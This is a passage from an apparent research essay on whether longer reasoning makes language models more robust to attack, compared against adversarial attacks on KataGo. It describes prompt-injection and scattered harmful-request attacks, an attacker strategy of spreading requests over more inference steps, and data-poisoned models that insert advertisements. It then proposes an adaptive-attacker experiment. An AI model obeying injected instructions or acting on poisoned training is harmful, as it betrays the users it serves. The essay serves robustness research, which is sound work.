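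The best evidence against the weak-attacker explanation is the soft-token attack on OpenAI's models. The researchers sampled the models' own reasoning at different lengths and tuned the attack to make the models more likely to produce that reasoning followed by the wrong answer. When they tested the attack on new problems, longer reasoning still lowered its success rate on nearly every task. However, the problems were short arithmetic questions with an explicit rule, which is about the easiest setting for a defender.

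### Better reading of instructions

The gains could also be real but come from reading the prompt more carefully. When attackers hide instructions in a web page, a model that reasons longer has more chances to detect that the instructions did not come from the user.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests a related ability by spreading the parts of a harmful request across a long text, so that the model must combine them to recognise the aim. As reasoning effort increased over three levels, the share of safe answers rose from 7 to 60 to 76 percent. Most of this improvement came from the model recognising the harmful aim more often, as the share of cases in which it failed to do so fell from 72.7 to 21.7 to 13.0 percent. The paper cautions that the result may not apply to all language models.

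This may also explain why extra reasoning did little against the direct harmful requests that Wu and colleagues tested. Those requests were undisguised, so interpreting them took no extra reasoning. If this explanation is right, reasoning protects a model against attacks that are hard to interpret, and does much less when the model interprets a request correctly but has not learned to refuse it.

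Further reasoning also helps little once a language model has understood the rule and where each instruction came from. In OpenAI's human testing, prompts written against other reasoning levels worked about equally often at the three highest levels, which is consistent with this. In Go, there are always more positions to search, so KataGo's win rate keeps improving slowly as search increases over a very wide range.

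The scattered requests are also the closest equivalent in these experiments to depth in Go. With little reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b did worst when it needed several steps of inference to find a request's aim, and more effort helped most in these cases. An attacker might respond by spreading the request over more steps than the model will work through, just as the cyclic adversary learned to set traps that take longer to close.

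### Flaws that more reasoning does not reach

The remaining explanation is that the cyclic attack exploits an unusually deep flaw, which the search inherits from the value network and whose consequences the attacker can delay. Few prompt injections combine these features.

Language models can have flaws of this kind too, as *Thought-Transfer* (2026) shows with models trained on tampered data. One group had learned to insert advertisements into their answers, and did so about 80 percent of the time whatever their reasoning budget. Another had learned a mistaken concept. Between 512 and 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the models partly corrected themselves and the attack's success fell by 12 percent, but the mistaken reasoning came back at 4,096 tokens and above. Longer reasoning still made the models significantly more accurate on ordinary benchmarks. KataGo's search likewise improves its ordinary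 play much faster than its defence against rings.

Not every attack on KataGo keeps working as search increases. One attack on the nine-round network, in which the attacker leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Testing only this attack would suggest that search protects Go programs well. The difference between the Go and language-model results therefore depends partly on which attacks researchers have studied. The contrast is between one of the most persistent attacks on a Go program and mostly fixed attacks on language models.

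### A like-for-like test

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a language model the way Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo. No published experiment appears to have done this in full. *Climbing the Hill* comes closest, but its attacker trained only against medium effort, and the paper reports results by effort level rather than tokens used.

The test should use agent tasks with a written rule and an outcome that software can check, such as whether the agent sent a particular email. Researchers would train one attacker against the model at low effort and continue training it at higher levels, as Wang and colleagues did when they increased KataGo's visits. Comparing it at high effort with a second attacker trained only at low effort would show how much of the defence comes from the second attacker's unfamiliarity with the high-effort setting. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks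 against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) already uses part of this design. It trains a new attacker for each defended and undefended version of a model, and tests each attacker on 108 unseen examples with eight attempts per example.

The researchers would then freeze both attackers and run them against every effort level, plotting attack success against the number of reasoning tokens used. A hundredfold range of tokens would allow a comparison with Go, where a 16-fold increase in visits was enough to show the trend. They would need roughly 430 independent attempts at each level to reliably distinguish a 10 percent success rate from a 5 percent one. AgentDyn, the benchmark in *Climbing the Hill*, has 560 test cases.

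Two baselines would make the curve easier to interpret:

- The model's error rate on the same tasks without an attack shows how much extra reasoning helps in general. If errors fall much faster than attack success, the model has the same weakness as KataGo.
- The model's success at the attacker's task when the user openly asks for it shows how much extra reasoning helps it carry out an injected instruction. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, switching on thinking raised the success of one attack on banking tasks from 58 to 80 percent, and this baseline would show whether greater competence was the reason.

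If language models have only faced weak attackers, the attacker trained at high effort should succeed about equally often at every effort level. If longer reasoning improves reading, attack success should fall at first and then level off, and the gain should shrink when researchers remove the rule from the prompt. To test McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis, researchers could repeat the experiment on versions of one model with different amounts of adversarial training. If it is right, the versions with more of this training should gain more from each doubling of tokens, even against an attacker trained on them.

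Most of the computation would go into training the attacker, since every attempt at high effort requires a long chain of reasoning from the victim. In Go, the computation an attacker needed rose roughly in line with the victim's search. The results should therefore include the computation used to train the attacker. If attacks succeed just as often at high effort but take ten times as much computation, the model has still gained some protection.
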